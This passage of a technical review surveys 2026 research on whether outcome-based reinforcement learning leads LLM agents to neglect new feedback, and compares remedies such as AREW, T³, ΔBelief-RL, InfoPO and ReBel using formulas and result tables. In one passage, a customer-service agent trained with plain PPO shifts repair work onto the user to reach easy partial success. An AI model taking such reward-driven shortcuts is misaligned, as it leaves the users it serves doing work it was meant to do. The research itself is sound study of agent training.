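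$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{8}R_s, \qquad R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}.$$

R_v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_s, the anchor reward, measures how probable the reply, with tokens m₁ to mₙ, would have been for the original model π_ref given the merged prompt i^full. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, R_s is √0.36 = 0.6, which adds 0.075 to the reward. In the therapy example, the merged prompt doesn't mention insurance, so a reply that relies on it should get a lower anchor reward.

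The anchor is too weak to outweigh the outcome, so every right reply scores above the group's average as long as at least one of the eight sampled replies is wrong. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the anchor still distinguishes among the replies, whereas ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal.

The table gives accuracy on maths problems in which the user corrects wrong facts. The supervised models learned to imitate correct single-turn answers.

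| Model | Before (%) | Supervised (%) | Outcome reward (%) | Outcome and anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 80.9 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 51.9 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward alone, which raised accuracy in all four models. The anchor added at most 2 points and lowered the score of one model. It helped more when the user added facts instead of correcting them, adding 4 to 8 points over the outcome reward alone. Training with the anchor left single-turn accuracy about the same, so better arithmetic can't explain its results. Single-turn accuracy isn't reported for models trained with the outcome reward alone.

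These results count against the idea that outcome-based reinforcement learning generally makes models neglect new information. They also fit the explanation that the decisive factor is whether an agent can earn the reward without using feedback. The filter selected conversations in which the history was misleading the model, so a model that kept to its earlier reasoning would usually have failed to earn the reward.

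### More attempts or better use of feedback

A model that improves over several turns may have used the feedback, or it may have succeeded because it had more tries. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects using 13 open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. In one condition, it tried again after a wrong answer with its previous attempt in view. In another, it wrote feedback for itself, and in a third, it received feedback from another model, the teacher. The table gives the average gain in accuracy between the first and tenth attempts, using the best teacher for each model in the third condition.

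| Task | Retrying (points) | Own feedback (points) | Best teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain seen with the best teacher. Feedback accounts for only the rest, but that is still a substantial 10 to 17 points, so models can use good advice.

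The remainder is only a rough measure of feedback use. Choosing the best of many teachers after the fact exaggerates the benefit of teaching. On the programming and visual tasks, the teacher also received details such as the number of tests passed, so some of the benefit comes from information that the retrying model lacked. However, the retrying model also gets some feedback, because another attempt means that its last answer was wrong, and this could make the remainder too small.

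*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents explore by varying what they sample from a fixed distribution and don't update a predictive model of their surroundings from what they observe. About half of the improvement in the retry results fits this account. The extra gain from good teachers is harder to explain this way, because the content of the advice made a difference.

The receiving model mattered far more than the teacher. Differences between receiving models accounted for 77–97% of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers for 1–12%. A good first answer did not guarantee good revision. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of the smaller Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. Cupiał and colleagues tested the models as released, so they can't say which part of training made Gemma better at revising.

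A feedback ablation can serve as the retry baseline for trained agents, because it keeps the number of turns the same and removes only the information in the replies.

### Current frontier agents

Newer and larger models still have trouble with changed information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned single questions into conversations of up to seven turns. The user adds details, switches tasks and revises earlier details, for example by changing the location of a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn. Each conversation ends with the original question fully specified, so its known answer still applies.

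GPT-5.5's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 98.0% to 82.0%. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80% and Gemini from 86% to 84%, or three tasks and one task out of 50. Three other models scored zero on the repairs in conversation. At least one of them, GPT-5.1, often ran out of tool calls, which has little to do with ignoring the user. The conversations mix three kinds of change, so the main results don't show how much of the loss comes from ignored revisions.

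In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environment instead of the request. They took command-line tasks that an agent could solve and broke an assumption behind each solution, for instance by making the folder where the agent saved its results read-only. The tasks remained solvable, but the agent had to discover the change itself. The table gives success rates before and after the change on three sets of tasks.

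| Model | Endless Terminals (%) | TB-Lite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |

Some of these losses would occur even in an agent that noticed everything, because the changed tasks take extra work. To check this, Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions without explaining how to deal with it. This recovered a substantial part of the loss, so finding and recognising the problem was a large part of the difficulty. The agents often saw evidence of the change, but the weaker ones were more likely to repeat the failed approach and give up early. The stronger ones worked out the cause and changed their plan. GPT-5.5 has an advantage in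 this comparison, because the researchers kept only tasks that it had solved at least once both before and after the change.

Standard post-training for agents raised success on both the original and the changed tasks but left a sizeable gap between them. Adding changed environments to training narrowed the gap on changes the agents had not trained on. Ordinary training therefore gave these agents too little practice at adapting, though it didn't make them worse at it in absolute terms.

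*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-5.5 and found almost the reverse of interaction under-utilisation. In each of its 60 small worlds, the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change a fact. The rules state that whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the task impossible. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two other models read that record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes.

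After the mistake, GPT-6 Luna and the Claude models almost always gave up the blocked change or tried it while saying that it would fail. They had taken in the new evidence and could work out what it implied, but they had trouble applying a rule from the start of the task. A one-sentence reminder alongside the rule prevented a third to a half of the mistakes, and putting the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. The worlds are artificial and the task is unusual, but these agents did not favour early context over new evidence.

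### How much imitation explains

Copying earlier replies doesn't require outcome-based reinforcement learning. In 2020, before developers trained models to work as agents, GPT-3 could already continue patterns from examples in its prompt. Wan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues later found strong copying in released models before training them further. Those models had already been through their developers' training, so reinforcement learning may still have played a part. Comparing them with the raw pre-trained versions would be more informative, but those versions are hard to run as agents.

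The medical agent's high belief consistency may come from imitating its own earlier scores. It gives its support scores in the same format every time, so the easiest continuation is to repeat the previous ones with small changes. Changing the order of the diagnoses between turns would test this. An agent that copies by position would leave the highest score in the same place, even though a different diagnosis was now there.

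Other failures need a different explanation. Agents that overlooked solution.sh had no earlier reply about it to copy, and deleting gpt-oss-120b's past reasoning raised its use of the file only from 35.8% to 40.4%. Belief inertia in ALFWorld also persisted when researchers cut the history to two turns.

A habit that was there from the start also can't explain why the medical agent's dependence on replies fell during training, unless training strengthened the habit. The toy model of revision shows how training could do this, and single-turn training on maths did make models repeat wrong answers more often. But nobody has measured copying attention before and after outcome-based training on a task like the medical one, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment the outcome reward made models better at accepting corrections.

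Conversational inertia also differs from reliance on early context. Wan and colleagues found that attention to the initial instructions fell as the conversation grew, while attention to the agent's own replies rose. An agent that copies itself will therefore seem to rely on the patient's opening history only if its first scores reflect that history and its later replies copy them.

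## Changing the training signal as a test of the cause

If poor credit assignment makes agents neglect new evidence, better credit assignment should make them use it. Several groups have changed the training signal in ways that can test this. Their agents almost always scored higher, but few of the experiments measured whether the agents relied more on new evidence.

### Moving credit between steps

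Zou and colleagues designed a remedy for self-locking called AREW, short for advantage reweighting. It gives each step a directional critique, a label of +1 if the step helped, −1 if it didn't and 0 if the method takes no view. Questions and belief updates get separate labels. AREW turns the labels into weights and adds them to the advantages:

$$\hat A_t \leftarrow A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} +1/|P| & \text{if } z_t = +1 \\ -1/|N| & \text{if } z_t = -1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

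Here z_t is the label of step t, |P| and |N| are the numbers of steps labelled +1 and −1 in the episode, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

One test task is FloDial, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to find the fault in a device. A question gets +1 for the answer "Yes", 0 for "No" and −1 for "Unknown". Suppose the agent asks five questions and then names the wrong fault. The critic predicted a reward of 0.3 throughout, so each question starts with an advantage of −0.3. The table uses λ = 1.

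| Reply | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weight | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Advantage before | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Advantage after | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Training now reinforces the first two questions even though the episode failed. The positive weights always add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so AREW moves credit between steps without changing the total of −1.5. It doesn't change the reward or what the critic learns to predict.

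The formula applies only when an episode contains labels of both signs, so if every question in an episode fails, the question labels provide no correction. AREW can amplify good questions that the agent already asks occasionally, but it can't introduce ones the agent never asks.

### Where the labels come from

In the film task, the question labels follow the action-selection score described earlier, except that repeated and invalid questions also get −1. The label doesn't depend on what the agent does with the answer, so it can supply the credit that is missing in self-locking, where a good question goes unrewarded because the agent doesn't use the answer.

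Most update labels use the true answer. In the film task, an update after an informative question gets +1 if it moves the guess closer to the user's true weights. In FloDial, an update after a "Yes" or "No" gets +1 if support for the actual fault rises. Besides redistributing credit, these labels therefore give the agent information at each turn about whether it moved towards the truth. An agent could improve because of this extra supervision even if self-locking had not been its problem.

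The rules for MediQ are stranger. A question gets +1 if it isn't a repeat and the patient can answer it, whether or not the answer bears on the diagnosis. After an "Unknown" reply, an update gets +1 if the right diagnosis keeps the same lead or deficit over its strongest rival. After any other reply, the label comes from the test described earlier, which swaps a single reply for "unknown":

$$z_t = +1 \iff \lVert w_t^{\mathrm{cf}} - w_{t-1} \rVert_2 \le \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

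The agent's scores are w_{t−1} before the reply, w_t after the real reply, and w_t^cf after the imagined reply "unknown". The label is +1 when the real reply moved the scores at least as far as "unknown" would have.

The label doesn't depend on which way the agent's scores move. Suppose the woman's weight loss points to diagnosis B and the agent cuts its support for B from 0.5 to 0.2. It still gets +1, provided that "unknown" would have moved its scores less. The agent therefore has to learn from the final reward which way to move. An agent that never changes its scores also gets +1 every time, because both distances are zero, so the labels don't penalise ignoring new evidence completely.

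### Scores after AREW

Zou and colleagues compared plain PPO with two versions of AREW, one using only question labels and one using both kinds of label, on seven tasks with two models. They report notable gains in 27 of the 28 comparisons. In the other, the average reward rose by 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Qwen: PPO | Qwen: question labels | Qwen: both | Llama: PPO | Llama: question labels | Llama: both |
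|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 2 attributes per question | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 49.00 | 54.67 |
| Films, 3 attributes per question | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| Films, all 8 attributes | 30.52 | 39.62 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 55.61 | 61.28 |
| Films, all 6 attributes | 32.03 | 42.10 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 56.91 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
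| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 41.67 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

The film task with question labels alone is the best test of the cause, because those labels don't use the user's true weights. On the three-attribute version, they raised Llama's score from 11.00 to 73.00. Self-locking predicts such a rise if good questions had gone unrewarded. The question labels raised Qwen's score much less, and most of its rise to 80.33 came from adding the update labels, which do use the true weights.

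The six-attribute version fits the theory less well. Question labels alone raised Llama's score from 6.00 to 56.91, although random questions in this version are informative about 97% of the time. Unless the agent was choosing films far worse than at random, the labels could have done little except penalise repeated and invalid questions. Llama may have scored poorly under plain PPO simply because it kept repeating itself.

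AREW also raised the separate scores for the two skills. On the three-attribute task, Qwen's question score rose from 0.049 to 0.834. But these scores are computed by nearly the same rules as the labels, so training on the labels was bound to raise them. The scores GPT-5 gave using a rubric are more independent of the labels. On MediQ, they rose only from 0.275 to 0.335 for questions, but from 0.355 to 0.666 for updates.

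Question labels alone also improved the update scores, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that the two skills are coupled. But the update scores will also rise when replies contain more evidence, even if the agent is no better at reading the replies.

### Did reliance on the patient rise?

Zou and colleagues did not report a repeat of the feedback ablation or a belief consistency score for the AREW agent. If that agent scored 61.25% with the patient's real replies and about 55% without them, it would depend on the replies about as little as the trained agent in the original ablation did. If its score fell to 40% without them, it would depend on them about twice as much as the untrained agent did.

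The MediQ labels would distort a repeat of the test. All four diagnoses start at 0.5, and the labels reward the agent for preserving the right diagnosis's margin after "Unknown". If an agent learned this perfectly and every reply was "Unknown", the right diagnosis would end the consultation tied with at least one rival, and the agent would be right at most half the time. Its accuracy would fall sharply, mainly because it had learned not to update after "Unknown". Replacing the replies with another patient's would be a fairer test.

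This also bears on which agent the original ablation used. That agent's accuracy with "Unknown" replies was 55.50%, more than an agent could reach by following the update labels perfectly, so it probably wasn't trained with both kinds of label. If so, a run without both kinds reached 61.00% with normal replies, almost the same as AREW's 61.25%, and a good deal of the 10.75-point gain over plain PPO on MediQ could come from the choice of training run or algorithm.

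### Wrong labels

Zou and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels to find out how accurate they have to be. For questioning, their theory predicts that AREW improves the action-selection index, to first order, by an amount proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is a weighted share of correct labels. Labels that are right half the time should therefore produce no improvement. Flipping a share α of the labels multiplies the predicted improvement by 1 − 2α, if the weights stay about the same.

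| Labels flipped | Predicted improvement remaining | Films, 3 attributes (plain PPO: 18.3) | FloDial, hard (plain PPO: 21.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 60% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 40% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 30.3 | 23.3 |

AREW beat plain PPO at every level of label noise, which Zou and colleagues present as robustness. But on the film task, flipping 10% of the labels gave a score 25 points lower than flipping 20%, so training runs must differ widely for reasons unrelated to the labels. Even with half the labels flipped, which makes them pure noise, the agent scored 12 points above plain PPO. Gains of about that size on this task are therefore weak evidence for better credit assignment, and that includes Qwen's gain of about 14 points from question labels alone. The 62-point rise from 18.33 to 80.33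 is harder to dismiss.

Adding the same labels directly to the reward also raised the film score. With accurate labels, the score reached 73.67, a gain about nine tenths as large as AREW's. So most of the benefit came from the information in the labels and did not require moving credit within the episode.

The two methods' results differed more when some labels were wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped, adding the labels to the reward gave 32.33 on the film task, compared with 65.00 for AREW, but this gap is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. In another test, each −1 had a 30% chance of becoming +1. The agent with the altered reward produced 5.94 positively labelled tokens for each negatively labelled one, compared with 1.58 for the AREW agent. When every +1 adds to the reward, an agent gains by producing more steps labelled +1, even if the labels are wrong. Under AREW,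 the total positive weight in an episode is always 1, however many such steps there are.

The agent improved slowly when the correction strength, λ, was small, while a large λ produced fast early gains that often ended in collapse.

### Leaving the repairs to the user

The same remedy changed behaviour on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In its telecom tasks, the agent can use the company's tools, and the user can run checks and make repairs on their own side. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with GPT-4o playing the user.

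With plain PPO, the agent increasingly talked the user through repairs and used its own tools less. Around step 60, most of its successes came from repairs the user carried out, and tasks that needed the agent's own tools remained hard. Over 70 steps, the AREW agent kept using its tools and reached an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for plain PPO.

This supports the idea that outcome rewards can lead an agent to take the easiest route to partial success and leave its other skills undeveloped. It isn't an example of ignored feedback, because an agent that guides someone through a repair has to use what that person reports.

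In a version without a user, Zou and colleagues took the negative labels from failed or repeated tool calls and the positive ones from the benchmark's signs of progress, such as the agent's first match with an action the evaluator expects. AREW raised the reward and sharply reduced tool errors without making episodes longer. But an expected action is part of the solution, so here again the positive labels revealed some of the answer to the agent as well as assigning credit.

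### Ending stalled episodes

The group's earlier paper on the belief trap proposes a method, T³, that cuts off the useless end of a training episode. T³ measures how much each turn narrows the set of possible answers. If k turns in a row narrow it by no more than a small threshold, the episode ends. In the circuit task, where the agent has to identify hidden circuits from a list of candidates, k is 3. If the number of remaining candidates falls from 10 to 6 and then stays at 6 for three turns, the episode ends there.

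Zou and colleagues adapted the rule to each task. The table gives scores without and with T³.

| Task | Episode ends when | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number | A guess contradicts earlier replies | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identifying circuits | Three turns eliminate no candidate | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explaining a puzzle | Five replies in a row are "unknown" | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
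| Estimating film preferences | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommending a film | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

On the circuit task, ending episodes at random with a 10% chance at each step raised PPO's score from 61.67 to 69.00, a little under half of the gain from the proper rule. Part of the benefit therefore comes from shorter episodes in general. A 20% chance lowered the score to 57.50 and a 50% chance lowered it to 13.17, so the timing also matters.

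With T³, GRPO gained 30 points on guessing numbers, which doesn't fit the explanation that T³ protects good early questions. Under GRPO, if an attempt that T³ cuts short gets no reward, its good early questions get its negative score, just as they would have if the attempt had continued and failed.

Another explanation is that the rule changes what earns the reward. Without T³, an agent could make a guess that contradicted an earlier reply, recover and still succeed, whereas T³ ends the attempt at the first such guess. If that attempt earns nothing, training directly penalises the agent for failing to use feedback, which is a stronger intervention than assigning credit to earlier moves more accurately.

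The gains were larger for Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters than for the 3-billion-parameter model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that weak models enter the trap so early that truncated episodes contain little worth learning from. Their main results cover scores, training rewards and response length, and they also plot how often training cut episodes short. They don't test what happens when the trained agents stop receiving feedback.

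### Rewarding a rise in belief

Three other methods add a reward for some sign that the agent has used evidence. In Twenty Questions, Auzina and colleagues reward a turn for making the model's belief in the secret word rise. If b_t is the probability the model gives to the word after turn t, the extra reward is

$$\lambda \max\left(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\ 0\right).$$

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.04, its logarithm rises by 1.39, so with λ at 0.1 the turn's reward is about 0.14. The method, ΔBelief-RL, compares this turn with the same turn in 15 other games, so two questions in one game can get different credit.

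This formula does not penalise a fall in belief. An agent whose belief goes from 0.01 to 0.04, back to 0.01 and up to 0.04 again receives the bonus twice, although its overall progress is the same as if its belief had risen once. Penalising falls would prevent this, but Auzina and colleagues found that training went worse when they did so, because large negative values outweighed the outcome reward.

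As in the 4-billion-parameter model, the method did better than rewards for whole games in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising success from 16.5% to 24.8%. The habits carried over to other tasks. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the larger agent's success rate on a single try was 28.5 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained on whole games. In customer service, it adjusted its questions to the user's answers, while the agent trained on whole games often got sidetracked.

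The size of the bonus was critical. A λ of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

ΔBelief-RL comes closest to showing that better credit assignment makes an agent more responsive, because Auzina and colleagues also measured belief growth after each kind of training. But the smaller model gained 8 points without the larger model's faster belief growth, so a remedy can raise scores without making the agent's belief respond more to the replies.

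### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, build something close to a feedback ablation into the reward. After each reply, they take the agent's actual next action and compute how probable it was with the reply in view. They then replace the reply with "No information found" and compute the probability again:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

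For each token k of the L tokens in the next action, the model assigns probability p_k with the reply in view and q_k with the placeholder in its place. If the tokens typically have probability 0.6 with the reply and 0.3 without it, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The credit goes to the question that produced the reply.

This reward can be computed without the true answer, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A reply that misleads the agent earns as much as a decisive symptom. Training therefore relies on the outcome reward to keep the changes useful. InfoPO sets the weight of the new signal with what Kong and colleagues call a gate. The signal gets half its nominal weight when all attempts at a task earn the same reward, and less as their rewards spread out.

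The table averages 13 scores from three benchmarks. One of the scores can exceed 1, so the averages aren't success rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best of three other reinforcement-learning methods | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

Without the gate, InfoPO did about as well as the other methods, and its training was less stable. The agent also asked many more generic, open-ended questions and held longer conversations. With only the reward for responding to feedback, Qwen3-4B ended up slightly below its untrained score. The main results don't test a range of weights for this reward, but these two versions show that giving it too much influence does harm, since an agent can react strongly to replies without using them well.

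InfoPO may also help for a reason unrelated to neglected feedback. Early in training, all the rollouts had the same outcome in 31% to 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's groups on two of the benchmarks, and in 76% on τ²-bench. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, so almost any sensible extra signal could help.

The agents' behaviour is some evidence that InfoPO improves information gathering. On the two benchmarks with shorter conversations, agents trained with InfoPO took more turns early in training. Later in training, they asked their most useful questions in the first few turns and then acted. Agents trained with the comparison methods took fewer turns from the start and often acted before they knew enough.

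Kong and colleagues also prove that success requires a minimum amount of this information gain. If there are M equally likely answers and the agent is to be wrong with probability at most δ, the expected total must be at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1),$$

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. With four answers and 61% accuracy, the minimum is about 0.29. The proof assumes that the agent has no clue to the answer at the start, so the minimum doesn't apply to MediQ, where early context is often enough for a correct diagnosis.

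### Rewarding beliefs that turn out right

In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the agent write down what it believes about the world, such as where an object is, before each action. Their method, ReBel, rewards the agent for the share of checkable statements that the next observation confirms. It waits to score any other statement until there is evidence for or against it. ReBel also compares each action only with others that the agent took while holding the same belief, so a good action based on a mistaken belief doesn't compete with one based on a correct belief.

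With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ReBel completed 93.2% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. This comparison isn't quite fair, because only ReBel started with supervised training on example runs. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues started every version with this training and added the parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Success on ALFWorld (%) |
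|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9 |
| Adding written beliefs | 78.1 |
| Adding comparison of steps with the same belief | 93.0 |
| Adding the reward for confirmed beliefs | 96.9 |

The reward for confirmed beliefs added only the last 3.9 points, or five of the 128 test tasks. The full method averaged 93.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so this last gain could easily be chance. Writing beliefs down and comparing similar cases added far more. Comparing similar cases changes how credit is assigned, and its gain of about 15 points is some of the better evidence that crude credit assignment holds agents back.

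A reward for confirmed beliefs could even discourage exploration, because an agent can predict what it will find in a place it has already searched but risks a wrong prediction when it opens an unfamiliar cupboard. In ReBel, the task reward has to outweigh this incentive. Tang and colleagues report success, episode length and training efficiency, but they don't test how much the agent's choices depend on its observations.

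A more direct approach is to reward the use of facts that have changed. Suppose a user moves to a new city and later asks for a nearby restaurant. The agent is rewarded for using the new city and penalised for using the old one. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-3B, this kind of reward raised accuracy on unseen conversations from 9.0% to 16.7%. Because the old fact gives the wrong answer, the score itself shows that the agent relied on some new information. But this was a single run, and the agent still failed on five out of six questions.

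### What a successful remedy proves

A remedy can work without removing the original cause. Labels that reward informative questions should help any agent that asks poor ones, whether it learned to through self-locking, never knew what to ask, or started repeating itself. The remedies also differ in what they add besides credit assignment, and in whether anyone checked the agent's reliance on feedback after training.

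| Method | Uses the true answer in its extra signal | Evidence on reliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| AREW | In most update labels | Scores for questions and updates only |
| T³ | In the film tasks | None in the main results |
| ΔBelief-RL | Yes | Belief growth over a game, compared with whole-game training |
| InfoPO | No | Effect of replies on the next action, the quantity it rewards |
| ReBel | No | None |

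The methods also depend to different degrees on the agent's existing ability to use feedback. ΔBelief-RL rewards a question only if the model's own belief moves, and InfoPO only if the agent's next action changes. If an agent ignored every reply, both rewards would be zero for every question and would not help it improve. The success of these two methods suggests that their agents were at least partly responsive to feedback before training. AREW's question labels can reward a good question even when the agent ignores the answer, so they are better suited to training an agent that ignores feedback entirely.

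A good question may get no credit because the final reward is noisy or because the agent doesn't use the answer, as in self-locking. A better experiment would separate the two causes. In the earlier example, a decisive question raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by 35 points for an agent that always used the reply, but by only 7 for one that rarely did. For the second agent, rerunning the rest of the consultation hundreds of times after each question would remove most of the noise from the measurement of those 7 points, without giving the agent any outside information. If its questions then improved quickly, noise was the main problem.

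If they didn't, the next step would be to have a stronger model read the same replies during training and to credit each question by how much it helped that model. The question would now earn the full 35 points. If self-locking is the cause, this should improve the agent's questions much more than removing the noise does, and the better questions should help the agent learn to update. The stronger model would be used only to assign credit, not in the final test.

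Even if a remedy clearly made the agent use new evidence, that would not show whether reinforcement learning had caused the neglect. Testing the cause requires a comparison with the untrained agent. InfoPO's measure takes little compute, because it needs only the model's probabilities with and without each reply. Researchers could apply it to a fixed set of consultations before training, after plain outcome training and after a remedy. The results would show whether plain training made the agent less responsive and whether the remedy reversed the loss. If responsiveness stayed level under plain training and rose only with the remedy, the remedy would have taught the agent a skill it lacked before training.
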